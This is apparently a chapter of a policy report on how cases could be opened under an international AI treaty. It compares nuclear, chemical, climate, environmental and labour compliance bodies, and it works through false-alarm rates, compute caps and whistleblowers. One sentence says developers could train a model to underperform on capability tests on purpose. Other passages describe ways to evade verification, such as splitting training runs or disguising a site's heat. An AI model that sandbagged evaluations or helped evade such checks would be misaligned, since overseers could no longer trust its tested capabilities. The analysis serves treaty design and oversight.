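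Jenkins had less reason to trust governments to judge cases by their importance for peace. Board members also vote with their allies, and support for findings fell from one case to the next between 1991 and 2011. The finding on Syria passed with 17 votes in favour, six against and 11 abstentions. A rule requiring 18 votes, a majority of all 35 members, would have blocked it.

### The fifteen months after June 2025

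The next finding against Iran began with information from a government. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at a rug-cleaning plant. Iran denied it, but in 2019 inspectors found traces of uranium there and at two other places. Iran never explained the traces to the agency's satisfaction.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting (Liechtenstein and Gambrell, *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran*, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. The Board needed a separate resolution to refer the case, and a Western diplomat said the Board might hold a special meeting that summer to pass one if Iran did not cooperate.

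Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The timing does not show that the finding caused the attacks. President Trump had already warned of possible air strikes, and some American personnel and their families had begun leaving the region before the vote. The finding may still have affected the timing of the attacks or made them easier to justify.

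Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Later that year, Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions through snapback, which did not require a referral from the Board. In June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, but again did not make a referral, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

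The IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight members abstaining, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reported that the remaining member could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

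Jenkins noted in 2010 that the Board usually reported a state to the Council within days of a finding, and that Iran was the only exception. Iran's second referral was also delayed, and the war probably explains much of that delay. The return of UN sanctions had also removed one reason for a referral, and Russia and China could veto any new measures. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely and reports that both governments joined Iran in a statement condemning the referral as lacking a legal basis. A prompt referral might therefore have achieved little.

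Even so, the agency knew much less about Iran's uranium by the time the case reached the Council. It estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. By September 2026 the agency could not determine how much had survived. Two months later, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, still argued in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect.

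A delay this long would be more serious under an AI treaty. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 per cent of that capacity. It would perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 1.7 × 10^24 a day, and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The run could start and finish between two quarterly board meetings. The same data centre could complete seven such runs in the 454 days between the finding on Iran and its referral.

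### What other agencies' staff can do

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a simpler staff trigger. Its members report each year how much of each chemical they made and used, and the secretariat compares the figures with the limits. If it sees a possible violation, it can ask the state for an explanation. If the state does not reply within about three months, or the matter remains unresolved, the secretariat must inform the Implementation Committee, a group of ten member states. The committee must then consider the case, even if the staff have not declared a violation and no government has complained.

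This procedure has become routine, partly because the consequences for states are mild. The committee usually asks for a plan to return to compliance, and poorer states can get money to carry it out. Violations are also easy to define, because the secretariat only has to compare a reported number with a limit. A treaty that capped training runs could work the same way for the runs that states declare.

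The secretariat can miss violations because it relies on states to report accurately. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, although members had reported almost no production. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The secretariat could not have discovered the increase from the reports alone.

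Staff of the chemical weapons agency, by contrast, cannot request a challenge inspection. But in April 2014 its director general, Ahmet Üzümcü, set up a fact-finding mission to look into reports of chlorine attacks in Syria. He relied on a general duty to uphold the convention's aims, and Syria agreed to the mission. The agency's Executive Council and the UN Security Council later supported it.

The mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2018, member states voted to let the staff identify those responsible. Investigators then concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The director general had helped to start this process, which no government had formally requested.

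Syria's case would be hard to repeat with a more powerful state. Syria had joined the convention only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and could not easily refuse the mission. The United States or China could refuse a mission that the treaty did not provide for. If negotiators want the agency's staff to be able to open cases, they should write that power into the AI treaty.

### How much could an AI agency see for itself?

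Letting the staff start a case is useful only if they learn of violations. By Findlay's count, the IAEA's secretariat detected only one major case by itself, North Korea, along with the smaller cases of South Korea and Egypt. In the other cases it depended heavily on governments, which did not always share what they knew.

The cases of Libya and Syria show that governments may withhold intelligence from an inspection agency. British and American specialists visited more than ten sites in Libya without the IAEA's knowledge before Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes. Israel warned the United States in 2006 about a suspected reactor in Syria and bombed it in September 2007. The IAEA received the American evidence only in April 2008, after Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. ElBaradei complained that the silence had made the agency look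 foolish.

Governments may also supply false or self-serving information. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA examined documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger and found that they were fake. Even genuine intelligence can be hard to use, because a government may share it only if the agency keeps it from other members, to protect an informant or a secret technology. The Board may then have to vote on evidence that it cannot see and that the accused state cannot properly answer.

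An AI agency would probably be most effective at declared data centres. Its inspectors could count chips, put seals on equipment and measure electricity use. They would need company records to interpret the power readings, because training a new model can use about as much power as running an existing one for customers. The treaty should require states to declare a large data centre before building it, to avoid a dispute like the one Iran raised over Natanz.

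Past violations of an AI treaty would be harder to detect than past nuclear violations. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at the Syrian site even though Syria had razed the building. A finished training run leaves no comparable trace on the premises. The best evidence is the computer logs and the model itself, but an operator can delete the logs and move the model elsewhere. Staff would need to act quickly, or have meters and sealed records in place before anyone became suspicious.

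The agency would depend mostly on others for leads about undeclared sites. It could buy satellite images and study chip sales, but the first solid lead might come from an intelligence service or a dissident, as with Natanz. A staff trigger would let a government pass on its suspicions privately, so that the staff could check them before anyone made a public accusation. An independent check is also useful after a public accusation. Netanyahu had obvious reasons to accuse Iran over the warehouse, but IAEA inspectors later found traces of uranium there.

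A check of this kind can greatly change how likely other governments should think a violation is. In the earlier example, an unreliable rival's complaint raised the estimated chance of a violation from 5 to 9.5 per cent. Suppose the agency then measures the site, using a method that finds an unexplained load in 80 per cent of cases with a violation and 10 per cent of cases without one. The estimate rises to 46 per cent if the agency finds such a load and falls to about 2 per cent if it does not. This calculation assumes that the agency's evidence is independent of the rival's. If the rival also supplied the measurements, the agency would be counting the same evidence twice.

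The agency may be unable to make the check at all. Syria refused to let inspectors return to the bombed site, and the staff took until 2011 to conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Under a rule like paragraph 19, the staff could open a case on the grounds that they had been unable to verify compliance. An innocent state might also refuse a visit to protect a company's trade secrets, so the staff should first have to offer managed access. If the state still refused, they could report the refusal to the board without claiming to know what was inside.

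## Can a case start or escalate automatically?

Someone has to send a report even when it records only that a state refused a visit, and a director general who fears a quarrel with a powerful government may hold it back. An automatic trigger removes that choice because the treaty sets a condition and a case opens when it is met, whether or not anyone wants to accuse the state.

Diplomats also call penalties "automatic" when they follow without a further vote. A treaty can open cases automatically without imposing penalties automatically, or the reverse. For example, a missed deadline could automatically open a case that ends with nothing worse than a letter. Under a different treaty, a complaint that a government chose to file could lead to sanctions without a vote. Automatic penalties are harder to accept because mistakes do more harm and governments lose a decision they are used to making.

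### Conditions that could open a case

Any of four conditions could trigger a case under an AI treaty: a missed report, a measured quantity above a limit, a failed capability test, or loss of the ability to verify compliance. They differ in how much judgment someone must exercise before a case opens.

Of the possible automatic triggers, a missed report requires the least judgement. The agency knows which states must declare their large data centres and by what date, so a clerk can see which declarations are missing. The drafters still have to define what counts as a report, or a state could meet the requirement by filing an empty form.

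Comparing a measured quantity with a limit is just as simple, but deciding what to measure and how much error to allow is harder. Electricity is easy to meter but only loosely related to what the treaty would restrict. Total training computation is closer, but the agency would have to calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and how busy they were. The data centre in the earlier example, with 50,000 chips at 40 per cent of capacity, performs 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. At 50 per cent it would perform 1.25 × 10^26 in the same time, so an agency that overestimated the load could wrongly conclude that an operator had exceeded the limit.

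A capability test requires the most judgment. A case might open if a model can break into a test network without human help, however much computation went into training it. This measures the danger more directly than any meter reading. But examiners would have to choose the tasks, the tools the model gets, the time it has, and the number of successful break-ins that count as a failed test. A developer can also train its model to do badly on these tasks so that it passes, which makes a failed test much stronger evidence of danger than a pass is of safety.

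Losing the ability to verify falls somewhere in between. It is easy to record a dead meter or a locked gate, but harder to say who caused the gap and how long it must last before it matters. In mid-2026 a UN official, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Security Council that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge across all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities and judged that it could not restore it, according to the United Nations' meeting transcript, *Non-proliferation*. Iran had stopped applying its additional inspection agreement in February 2021, but the agency also reported a significant deterioration after the American and Israeli attacks that began on 28 February 2026.

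If every loss of access counted as a violation, Iran would have been blamed for the effects of other countries' bombs. A loss of access could instead open a case without anyone being blamed at that stage. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard agreement similarly lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, without first finding a violation.

### The Paris committee's 208 cases

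The Paris climate agreement is the best current test of opening cases automatically. Its compliance committee has 12 expert members and follows the *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). A state can ask the committee to look at its own difficulties, but it cannot bring a complaint against another state. The committee itself "will initiate" a case when a state has not submitted a climate plan, a mandatory report or a required statement on climate finance, or has not taken part in a review session with other member states.

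Members of the Paris Agreement had to submit their first progress reports by the end of 2024 and new climate plans by 10 February 2025. When the agreement's compliance committee met in April 2025, 171 of the 195 members had not sent a plan and 37 had not sent all their reports, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). The committee opened a case for each failure, 208 in all, but none for the six late plans and 11 late sets of reports that arrived before the meeting ended.

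Readers can follow these cases over the next 15 months in the UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) and *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

| Committee meeting | States without a new plan | States with reports missing | Cases closed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 171 | 37 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 130 | 28 | 50 |
| March 2026 | 55 | 15 | 138 |
| July 2026 | 45 | 14 | 149 |

By July 2026, the committee had closed 72 per cent of the cases. States have continued to submit plans since then. A draft decision from the November climate summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), counts 167 states with new plans, which leaves about 27 without one.

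It is hard to tell how much of this the committee caused. The climate secretariat's legal director credited it with helping to resolve the first 50 cases. But the largest batch, 75 plans, arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, which included the annual climate summit in Brazil. Many governments would have wanted a plan to show there anyway, and there is no similar group of states that missed the deadline without facing a case to compare them with.

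An automatic rule can open far more cases than governments bring themselves. States have brought only twelve complaints against one another before environmental compliance committees. The Paris committee opened 208 cases at one meeting without any government having to accuse another.

The next steps again depended on people. In October 2025, more than 45 states had told the committee nothing about their missing documents. That number fell to 28 in March, and in July 12 states still had documents missing and had answered none of the committee's letters. Members disagreed about whether to name the 12 publicly. They had put off that decision in March, and they put it off again, inviting the states to a consultation in September instead. The committee has no stronger measure because its rules forbid penalties.

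States that did reply gave reasons such as a lack of money, missing emissions data, changes of government and armed conflict. A missed deadline looks the same whether a ministry has lost its staff or a government does not care, so the committee has to ask the state why it was missed before choosing a sensible response. An AI agency would have the same problem with a late declaration.

Even these simple conditions needed some interpretation. The committee decided that a country "maintains" a climate plan if it has one in the public registry that covers the present date. Members could not agree whether a new plan must run to a later year than the old one. They also disagreed about which countries count as developed and so must submit a statement on climate finance. None of the 208 cases concerned those statements.

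Errors in a report are much harder to handle than a missing report. The committee can consider them only if they are "significant and persistent" and the state consents. At its July meeting, the committee had 43 expert reviews of national reports to consider but had not yet agreed on criteria for "significant" or "persistent". In the automatic cases, its rules bar it from examining the content of the documents, so a state can close its case by submitting a weak plan.

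Missed filing deadlines suit automation because anyone can see that a document is absent. The state can hardly dispute it and can usually fix it by filing. A government with a secret training programme would probably file its declarations on time to avoid attention. A deadline rule would still help somewhat, because the government would have to put a false statement on record, which an inspection might later contradict. But to find the programme, the agency would have to rely on indirect signs, and some of its inferences would be wrong.

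### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 data centres and checks each one every week for signs of an undeclared training run. If 0.1 per cent of checks raise a false alarm, the 52,000 checks a year will produce about 52 false alarms, or one a week. Suppose also that a real violation occurs once every two years and the system catches it 90 per cent of the time, giving an average of 0.45 real alarms a year. Less than 1 per cent of all alarms would then be real.

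The share of alarms that are real is *vd*/(*vd* + *Ne*), where *v* is the number of violations a year, *d* the chance of catching each one, *N* the number of checks a year and *e* the error rate per check. Because violations are rare and checks are frequent, *Ne* is much larger than *vd* even when *e* is small, so most alarms are false. The Paris committee was in the opposite situation, because most states had missed the deadline and the chance of wrongly recording a plan as missing was close to zero.

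If every alarm opened a formal case, governments would soon stop taking open cases seriously. The agency could reduce the number of alarms by requiring two signals, such as a reading from an electricity meter and a heat image from a satellite. If each has the same accuracy as before and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in one check in a million. That is 0.052 false alarms a year, or about one every 19 years. The agency would catch 81 per cent of violations instead of 90, giving 0.405 real alarms a year, and about 89 per cent of alarms would be real.

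The result depends heavily on whether the two signals err independently. If they always err together, the second adds nothing. A heatwave could affect both, since a data centre then uses more electricity for cooling and may also look hotter from above. If one in ten of the meter's false alarms coincides with one from the satellite, and the agency still detects 81 per cent of violations, it gets 5.2 joint false alarms a year and only about 7 per cent of its alarms are real. If one in a hundred coincides, the share is still only 44 per cent.

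Two sets of figures from the same company's logs would be a poor pair of signals, because one error in the logs could make both wrong. Before the treaty relies on any pair of signals, an agency could test them at sites it knows to be compliant and count how often both give a false alarm at once.

The 81 per cent figure also depends on nobody trying to evade the system. When a case requires both signals, a violator has to hide only one. An operator that disguised its heat could defeat the rule even if its electricity meter was accurate.

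It would be better to allow a question after one signal but require two signals for anything more intrusive. The earlier test weighs the harm of a false accusation against that of a missed violation. By that test, acting on one signal is justified only if missing a violation does at least 116 times as much harm as troubling an innocent state. A confidential request for a week of power records might well meet that threshold, but an inspection probably would not. An agency could manage 52 such requests a year. With two independent signals, an inspection would be justified even if a needless one did seven times as much harm as a missed violation.

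### Weaknesses of limits on training computation

A limit on training computation is a less reliable trigger than a missed deadline, but computation is an obvious quantity for an AI treaty to limit. Developers can estimate it before a training run begins, whereas they may not know what the model can do until the run is over. The EU's AI Act already uses it to single out the largest models, and MIRI's draft treaty sets limits on it.

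Developers can train just below the treaty's compute cap, which makes false alarms much more likely. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP, a company can plan a run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and get almost the same model without breaking the treaty. Suppose the agency's estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. A run at 99 per cent of the cap will then appear to exceed it about 42 per cent of the time. If the agency opens a case only when its estimate is 15 per cent above the cap, the chance of a false alarm falls below 0.1 per cent. However, companies would soon learn about the margin, and some would use it to exceed the cap.

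A developer could also split a training run. One company might use 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, then send it to a partner in another country, which uses another 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further. Neither company has exceeded the cap, but the model has received 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The treaty could count all the computation that went into a model, including its earlier versions. Someone would then have to trace the model's history and answer questions that the agency could not settle by measurement. For example, they would have to decide whether the total includes computation used to write artificial training text, and whether a small model that learns from a large one's answers inherits the large one's total.

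Better training methods would weaken a fixed cap over time. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well within the cap. The data centre with 50,000 chips could then train it in about six days instead of 58, so the whole run could fit between two weekly checks.

Lowering the cap would help, but it would bring many smaller sites under the treaty. A data centre with about 5,600 chips could complete the smaller run in the original 58 days. The agency would have to check more sites more often, which would produce more false alarms. If the change needed everyone's consent, any government could block it. The treaty could instead schedule regular reductions that take effect unless the governing board votes to stop them, but nobody can know years ahead how fast methods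 will improve.

Exceeding a computation limit is therefore better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof that a model is dangerous. The agency could then use a capability test to judge how serious the case is, since the result does not depend on how efficiently the developer trained the model.

### Penalties decided in advance

Pierre Goldschmidt, the IAEA's former head of inspections, wanted the Security Council to decide some of the consequences of noncompliance before a case arose. *IAEA Safeguards* (Goldschmidt 2008) draws on the North Korean and Iranian cases to propose a generic resolution that would apply to any state the IAEA found in noncompliance.

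Under the resolution described in Ford (2009), *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”*, the IAEA would immediately get wider inspection powers in the state concerned. The state would have to accept a safeguards agreement that stayed in force even if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suspend sensitive work such as uranium enrichment for a renewable period. The wider powers would address a problem Mohamed ElBaradei described in 2005, when the agency needed to interview people, read purchasing records and enter some military workshops in Iran but had no clear right to do so.

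Bennett Ramberg, a former US State Department official, also proposed automatic punishment. Ramberg's timetable, which Ford quotes, would begin once the IAEA had found a material breach and the state had failed to correct it within a set time. In the first week, the Council would demand that the state reverse course within two weeks. All international trade with the state would stop in week three and all commercial flights in week five. A naval and air blockade would follow in week seven and military action in week nine.

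That is very fast for the Security Council, but not compared with an AI training run. If the 58-day run in the earlier example began on the same day as Ramberg's timetable, it would finish in week nine.

Christopher Ford, another former State Department official, had attended IAEA Board meetings on Iran from 2003 and shared the two men's frustration with Russian and Chinese vetoes. Ford at first doubted that the Council could legally impose measures on an unknown future offender, but found no persuasive reason why it could not. The more serious objection was that the proposals would move the Council's decision to the IAEA Board. Once the Council had adopted the general rule, a Board finding would determine whether a particular country faced sanctions. All five permanent members would then have to accept a decision to stop the penalties, rather than a decision to impose them. Ford doubted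 that they would ever agree to this arrangement.

Ford also expected the extra power to make the Board more political, and the Board's earlier behaviour supports this. In 2003, ElBaradei and the Board avoided the word "noncompliance" when using it risked only a referral. They would have had even more reason to avoid it if it had led to a blockade. Automatic penalties can therefore make a finding less likely, especially against a state with friends on the Board. American officials who did not want South Korea treated like Iran would have fought a finding much harder if it had carried automatic sanctions.

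Ford also objected that Ramberg's plan let a state escape by correcting the violation. Iran had generally let inspectors into secret sites eventually, after others had exposed them. If that counts as correcting the violation, a government loses little by trying to hide a site, since at worst it has to declare it. The problem would be worse with AI. A state that stopped a forbidden training run on the last day, or deleted the finished model in front of inspectors, could have kept a copy elsewhere. It would also keep what its engineers had learned.

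Ford nevertheless supported Goldschmidt's more modest version, as long as it focused on inspection powers and left punishment to the Council. That distinction would suit an AI treaty. An innocent government would have much less to fear from a finding that automatically gave inspectors access to training logs and staff than from one that automatically triggered a trade embargo, and board members would have less reason to avoid making the finding.

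In *Proliferation Alert!*, Trevor Findlay concluded that the noncompliance process as a whole "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic", because every case had been different and none had followed the path laid out in the IAEA Statute. Findlay wanted the agency to have room for solutions its founders had not foreseen. Careful definitions of noncompliance would not help much either, because people would still disagree about how to apply them to suspicious but ambiguous cases.

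The Paris committee's difficulty with "significant and persistent" errors supports this. But Findlay's argument is much stronger for findings and penalties than for opening a case, because a request for a missing declaration still leaves plenty of room for diplomacy. Flexibility also has drawbacks, since it allowed the Board to wait more than two years before finding Iran in noncompliance.

### Snapback against Iran

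The Security Council once accepted a procedure that could restore sanctions against a permanent member's wishes. In July 2015 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear deal between Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). The resolution prepared the way for lifting UN sanctions on Iran and included the snapback mechanism for restoring them.

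*Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) describes how UN sanctions could return under the Iran nuclear deal. A participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that it believed Iran was guilty of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted that resolution, the provisions of six earlier resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

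Resolution 2231 reversed the effect of the veto. Ordinarily, Russia or China could have vetoed a proposal to restore sanctions. Under the resolution, the proposal was to continue sanctions relief, so sanctions would return if the United States, Britain or France vetoed it, or if it won fewer than nine votes. Sievers and Daws describe the procedure as unique, although some of the Council's sanctions committees have occasionally used a similar rule, under which a decision stands unless every member rejects it.

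Penalties under the Iran nuclear deal were automatic only once a country had complained. In January 2020 Britain, France and Germany took Iran's violations to the deal's dispute process, then agreed to extend its 15-day deadline indefinitely. John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, said that the United States could still use snapback although it had left the deal in 2018, but the Europeans said that it was no longer a participant.

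Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, some weeks after the IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance. They could not wait much longer, because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October and the procedure took 30 days. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Britain told the Council in September that Iran had not met these conditions.

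In the Council's vote on 19 September, Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria supported continued sanctions relief, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which again won only four votes, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

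The voting rule almost certainly changed the outcome. Nine members opposed continued relief, so an ordinary proposal to restore sanctions might just have reached the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China would very likely have vetoed it. Under snapback, they needed nine votes to continue the relief, and only two other members joined them.

Russia and China have never accepted the result. Before the September vote, Russia said there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for snapback and called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed Iran was in significant non-performance. No neutral body had to confirm the complaint, although by then the IAEA had documented Iran's nuclear expansion in many reports.

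At the Council's mid-2026 meeting, Russia and China still argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that Iran's nuclear programme was no longer on the agenda. They tried to stop the meeting but lost the vote 11 to 2, with two abstentions. Britain and France said the resolution and the restored sanctions remained in force.

UN sanctions depend on governments to apply them, and two permanent members of the Security Council, Russia and China, consider the snapback sanctions on Iran void. Snapback therefore changed the Council's legal position more than it changed those two countries' policies. It also did not get inspectors back into Iran's bombed sites.

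Snapback would be hard to copy in an AI treaty. The Security Council had already imposed sanctions on Iran and could threaten to restore them, but it has no sanctions in place for forbidden training runs. Iran had accepted the deal in return for sanctions relief, and no permanent member risked being sanctioned itself. If the same rule covered the United States and China, either could bring sanctions on the other with a single complaint and a veto, so neither has any reason to agree to it.

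The treaty could apply the idea to the benefits it provides. For example, members might promise to sell one another advanced chips, and a finding of noncompliance could end a state's right to buy them after 30 days unless the governing board voted to continue it. The exporting countries could carry this out without the Security Council. Losing that right would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips, but very little on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

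## Should developers, employees and the public be able to start a case?

Automatic triggers depend on what somebody has measured or filed. An engineer at an AI company may know things that appear in no measurement or filing, for example that two training runs declared as separate are building the same model. A treaty benefits from this knowledge only if the engineer can tell the agency and the agency has to respond.

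A treaty could also give people outside government a right to have a report examined, which is stronger than a right to inform the agency but weaker than a right to open a case. The agency would have to look into the report and answer by a deadline, though it could still drop the matter.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much employees would reveal. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews were likely to work and could check a wide range of claims. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, included whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways to verify a treaty. They considered them simple and nearly ready to use, but were uncertain how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people take part in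 a violation and how loyal those people are.

The chance that someone reports a forbidden training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The agency then has an 87 per cent chance of hearing from at least one person if 200 people know, but only an 18 per cent chance if 20 do. A government can therefore protect a secret by choosing a small, loyal team, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

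### Who would complain, and why

A company has the best records of its own violation but also the strongest reason to delay reporting it. Because the treaty binds states, the company would also be giving evidence against its own government, which might try to stop it. Competition law suggests one way to encourage confessions. The US Justice Department promises immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses and meets its conditions, so each member has reason to fear that another will confess first. A similar promise could work when two companies in different countries split a training run to stay under the cap, but it would do little about a company acting alone.

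Rival companies hear about chip orders, hire one another's engineers and can test whether a competitor's model is better than its declared training would explain. But they may benefit from an inspection of a competitor even if inspectors find no violation, so the agency would need to check their evidence especially carefully.

Employees can see more than rivals or inspectors, but may lose their careers if they speak up. Some will have a grievance against a manager, which does not make their evidence false. An employee may also see only part of a project and mistake a permitted experiment for a forbidden one.

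Campaign groups, academics and people who live near a data centre rarely have inside evidence, but they can compare planning applications, electricity contracts and satellite images, and an AI company cannot fire them. However, they may pursue famous companies because doing so brings publicity and donations, and overlook an obscure site that matters more.

### The public's cases under the Aarhus Convention

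The Aarhus Convention lets the public start a case. The convention's members adopted its compliance rules under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Those rules, UNECE's *Review of Compliance* (2004), require the compliance committee to consider a complaint from the public unless it is anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or incompatible with the convention or the rules. Complaints must include supporting information, and the accused state has up to five months to reply.

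People have used this right far more than governments have used theirs. In *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, Clément counts 218 cases that the committee had received by 17 October 2024. The public brought 210 of them (96 per cent), states brought three, and the Meeting of the Parties, the convention's governing body, brought five. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* found that only two of the states' submissions accused another state, so the third was presumably about the submitting state's own compliance. The secretariat can also refer cases, but Clément's count includes no referrals, and none appears in the selection of findings by Schneider and Andrusevych (2026) in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025*.

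Some of the complaints the committee received were weak. It had numbered them up to 233 by 2026, according to Landmark Chambers' *Fresh Aarhus Challenges*, a commentary by barristers, some of whom have represented the British government before the committee. In one new case, an individual objected to how a Scottish council had approved an electricity substation. The plan had drawn 860 objections, but only two objectors had spoken at the meeting. The barristers called the alleged breach absurd. The committee had not yet decided whether to admit the complaint, but the British government had already had to prepare a response.

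Other complaints have changed national law. Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, counted more than 90 findings based on complaints from the public. Bechtel, a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth, said these findings had made it easier for campaign groups to challenge EU institutions and German authorities in court, and had led to limits on legal costs in Britain.

The committee has struggled to keep up with its cases, and in early 2025 it was still resolving ones from 2015 to 2017. Its nine members are volunteers, and they had two full-time staff at the time. In November 2025 the convention's members decided to keep contributions voluntary, although only about $20,000 was available for 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025). They also postponed a decision on Britain's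 compliance after concerns about a recent finding. In *Aarhus Convention*, written for a federation of environmental groups, Martins (2026) accused governments of deliberately underfunding the convention because they disliked its findings. The shortage is well documented, but other UN bodies were also short of funds, so the motive is harder to establish.

A public trigger under an AI treaty would probably produce fewer cases than the one under the Aarhus Convention, because an oversized training run has no visible victim to complain about it. Aarhus is a better precedent for complaints about events that people would notice, such as an unannounced data centre or an AI agent that has broken into a hospital's computers.

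Its deadlines would also be too long. If a complaint reached the accused government on the first day of the 58-day training run in the earlier example, the government could wait until three months after the run ended to reply. And the committee can gather information on a state's territory only if that state agrees.

### Workers, employers and forced labour in Myanmar

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, limits who can complain but gives some complaints more weight. Each member sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's annual conference. Employers and workers also sit on its Governing Body.

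Under Article 24 of the ILO constitution, an employers' or workers' organisation can submit a "representation" that a state has failed to observe a labour convention it has ratified. The Governing Body can ask the government for a statement and, if it receives no satisfactory answer, publish the representation. *Comparing the ILO Mechanisms*, by the international human rights federation FIDH, counted 252 representations. Workers' and employers' organisations can also use a separate procedure on the freedom to form unions, which had handled more than 3,300 cases. This procedure can be used even against states that have not ratified the relevant conventions.

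Article 26 allows a more serious complaint, which can lead to a commission of inquiry with three independent members. Any conference delegate or another state that has ratified the same convention can file one, and the Governing Body can also act on its own. FIDH's *Complaints Under Article 26 Regarding Violations of ILO Conventions* counted about 35 complaints. By March 2025 the ILO had set up 15 commissions, according to a factsheet from the International Organisation of Employers. The Governing Body decides whether to set up a commission, and in practice this takes strong support from governments, employers and workers.

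In June 1996, 25 worker delegates complained about forced labour in Myanmar. As each country has only one worker delegate, at least 24 of them represented workers in other countries. The military government could not easily punish them, and no victim had to sign the complaint.

The Governing Body appointed a commission in March 1997. Myanmar refused to let it in, so the commission held hearings in Geneva, travelled to the region and heard about 250 witnesses. It found abundant evidence that the army and civilian authorities were forcing people to carry loads, build roads and work on farms. But it could not determine whether the French oil company Total, or a gas pipeline the company was involved in, had benefited from helicopter pads reportedly built with forced labour.

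The commission's experience suggests how much an AI agency could learn from witnesses if a state kept inspectors out. Several engineers might convincingly describe a secret training programme, but they probably wouldn't know exactly how much computation it had used. A board could act on their evidence more easily if the treaty banned hiding a large data centre as well as exceeding the computation cap.

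Forced labour continued after the commission reported. In 2000 the ILO used Article 33 of its constitution for the first time and asked governments, employers and workers to review their relations with Myanmar. By 2007 Myanmar had agreed to a procedure that let victims seek redress. This was a real gain, but it came more than ten years after the complaint.

After Myanmar's 2021 coup, the ILO's Governing Body set up another commission itself. The authorities objected that nobody had filed a complaint about forced labour under the ILO constitution, the Myanmar Digital Newspaper reported. In June 2025 the conference again invoked Article 33, which it had used only twice before, according to the global union federation IndustriALL. Myanmar's labour ministry called the decision politically motivated and said it would not affect any businesses, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour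 dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025).

### Starting an inquiry under the EU's AI Act

The EU already has several ways to alert regulators to a large AI model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The data centre with 50,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP on the sixth day of its 58-day run, so the Commission should hear about the run long before it ended if the developer obeyed the rule.

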